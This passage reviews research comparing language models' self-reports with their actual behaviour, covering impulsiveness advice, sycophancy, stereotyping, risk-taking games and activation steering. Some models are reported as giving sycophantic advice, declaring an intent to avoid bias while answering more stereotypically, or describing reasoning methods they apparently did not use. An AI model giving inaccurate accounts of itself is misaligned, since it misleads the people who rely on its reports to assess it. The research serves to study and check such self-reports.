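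Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched questions and behaviour more closely. They rewrote 155 statements from psychological questionnaires so that each described the advice a language model tends to give, then turned each statement into scenarios in which a user asks for advice. They tested 25 language models on 2,262 scenarios. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half of the time.

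The mismatch between the language models' self-reports and their choices is only weak evidence against the self-reports. For this comparison, the researchers used only scenarios in which fewer than 70 per cent of people agreed on what to do, so that no answer was clearly right. Many people choose the impulsive action in such scenarios too. Someone can sincerely recommend thinking before acting and still advise a friend to act quickly when the arguments are evenly balanced. A rating in the middle of the scale also doesn't obviously correspond to choosing the impulsive action half of the time. The self-reports often failed to predict which language models would be more impulsive than others, which is stronger evidence against them.

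### Asking about the task itself

Broad traits predict particular actions poorly even in people, with correlations rarely above 0.20. People's intentions to do a particular thing are much better predictors of whether they do it, with a correlation of about 0.47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether the same is true of 11 language models. They gave the models some questionnaires about the Big Five personality traits, such as whether the model was cautious, and others about the task, such as whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. The researchers also varied whether the questionnaire and the task came in the same conversation.

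In the same conversation, the Big Five's correlations with behaviour were at most 0.07 on the tasks other than stereotyping. The specific questions predicted it much better, as the table shows. The last column gives the correlation between a language model's behaviour on the task in the two kinds of conversation.

| Task | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations | Behaviour across conversations |
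|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the questionnaire no longer predicted behaviour at all once it was moved to a separate conversation. The language models' self-reports changed fairly little between the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour changed completely, probably because the questionnaire had been influencing it. Each version asked about one of two opposite policies, such as seeking gains or avoiding losses, and the language models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just read about. If self-reports and behaviour match well in the same conversation, the questionnaire may therefore have worked as an instruction. Asking players in one of the economic games what they expected had a similar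 effect on their moves.

Language models' self-reports matched their behavior best on honesty. A model's description of how accurately it expresses confidence correlated with how reliably it did so, even in a fresh conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues call even this result provisional, because they couldn't apply one of their checks to the task.

The result for stereotypes was also stable, but the more firmly a language model declared that it intended to sort words without bias, the more its answers followed stereotypes. The researchers count this as a success for the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same pattern. An assessor who believed the declarations would choose the more biased system. She could instead treat firmer declarations as a sign of more bias, but only if she had already measured the relation, which requires measuring the bias itself.

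The correlations behind these averages also varied widely between language models. Claude 4.5 Haiku's self-reports predicted its behaviour well in the same conversation (0.75) and nearly as well in a separate one (0.65). For the largest version of Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Besides Claude, only Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Giving the language models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more consistent but didn't restore the correlation with behaviour for any of them.

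### Changing the report without changing the choice

All these studies compare questions and tasks that differ in wording, length and format, so a mismatch might arise only because the two put the network in different states. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues used *steering* to reduce this problem in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026). Steering adds a fixed pattern, called a direction, to a network's internal activity while it produces an answer. They could add the same direction whether the language model was filling in a questionnaire or gambling.

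The researchers tested four small language models on two questionnaires and two games, the card game and one in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. The directions came from four kinds of source. One was the difference between the network's activity on text about a risk-taker and its activity on text about a cautious person. The table gives the typical size of each effect as a multiple of the spread produced by random directions. The researchers treated anything below 3.5 as no better than random.

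| Source of the direction | Effect on choices | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles that don't mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The language model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 or 33.4, depending on the questionnaire |

Descriptions of a risk-taker made the language models describe themselves as risk-takers but didn't make them gamble more. This fits the earlier finding that an agreeable character changed the models' self-ratings but not their sycophancy. Directions taken from the models' own choices made them gamble more but didn't make them describe themselves as risk-takers.

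Instructions seemed to affect both self-reports and choices, but much of their effect on choices came from a shortcut. An instruction to take more risks in the card game is also an instruction to pick a larger number of cards. After the researchers removed such cues, only 32 per cent of the effect on choices remained. They also combined a direction that changes self-reports with one that changes choices, and reversed one of the two. In 69 to 89 per cent of these combinations, depending on the language model, the reported appetite for risk rose while gambling fell, or the reverse.

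The experiment shows that these networks can produce the report without using whatever produces the choice, but it doesn't show that the report and the choice normally conflict. Reports and choices that come from different places in the network may still match if the same training shaped both, as probably happened with Macbeth's flats.

The directions taken from a language model's own choices also worked almost only in the game they came from, keeping 7 per cent of their effect in the other game. These language models may have no general appetite for risk that governs both games. If so, better self-knowledge wouldn't help them judge whether they are risk-takers, because that question, unlike the question of how many cards they will turn over, has no correct answer.

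### Questions a language model can answer

Suppose an estate agency uses a language model to shortlist flats and wants to know how the model weighs rent against distance from the station. The agency could ask what weight the model gives to each of five named attributes. This is more promising than asking whether it is a careful adviser, which would tell the agency very little, because the question concerns one kind of choice and the agency can compare the answer with a few dozen shortlists. Specific wording alone doesn't make a self-description reliable, as the declarations about stereotypes show.

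The agency should ask under the conditions in which the language model will work, with the same instructions and the same sort of client. Asking in the same conversation may change the shortlist. That does no harm if the agency will always ask first, and might be useful, but the answer would then be weak evidence about shortlists made without the question. The agency could check whether the question changes the shortlists by comparing some made with and without it.

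Language models seem able to report some of their own processes but not others. GPT-4o gave a fairly accurate account of preferences it had learned from examples, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked how it had done a simple sum, described a method it doesn't seem to have used. The agency can't tell whether a self-report is accurate by how fluent or confident it sounds, but it could check whether the report is more accurate than a guess by a language model that has never seen the shortlists.

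Training a language model to describe itself accurately may improve its answers, provided that the answers used in training are based on what it actually does. The agency could work out how much weight the model gave each factor in its past shortlists of flats, train it to report those weights, and test it on shortlists of offices. Training it to give explanations that clients find convincing would be easier, but the explanations might not become more accurate.
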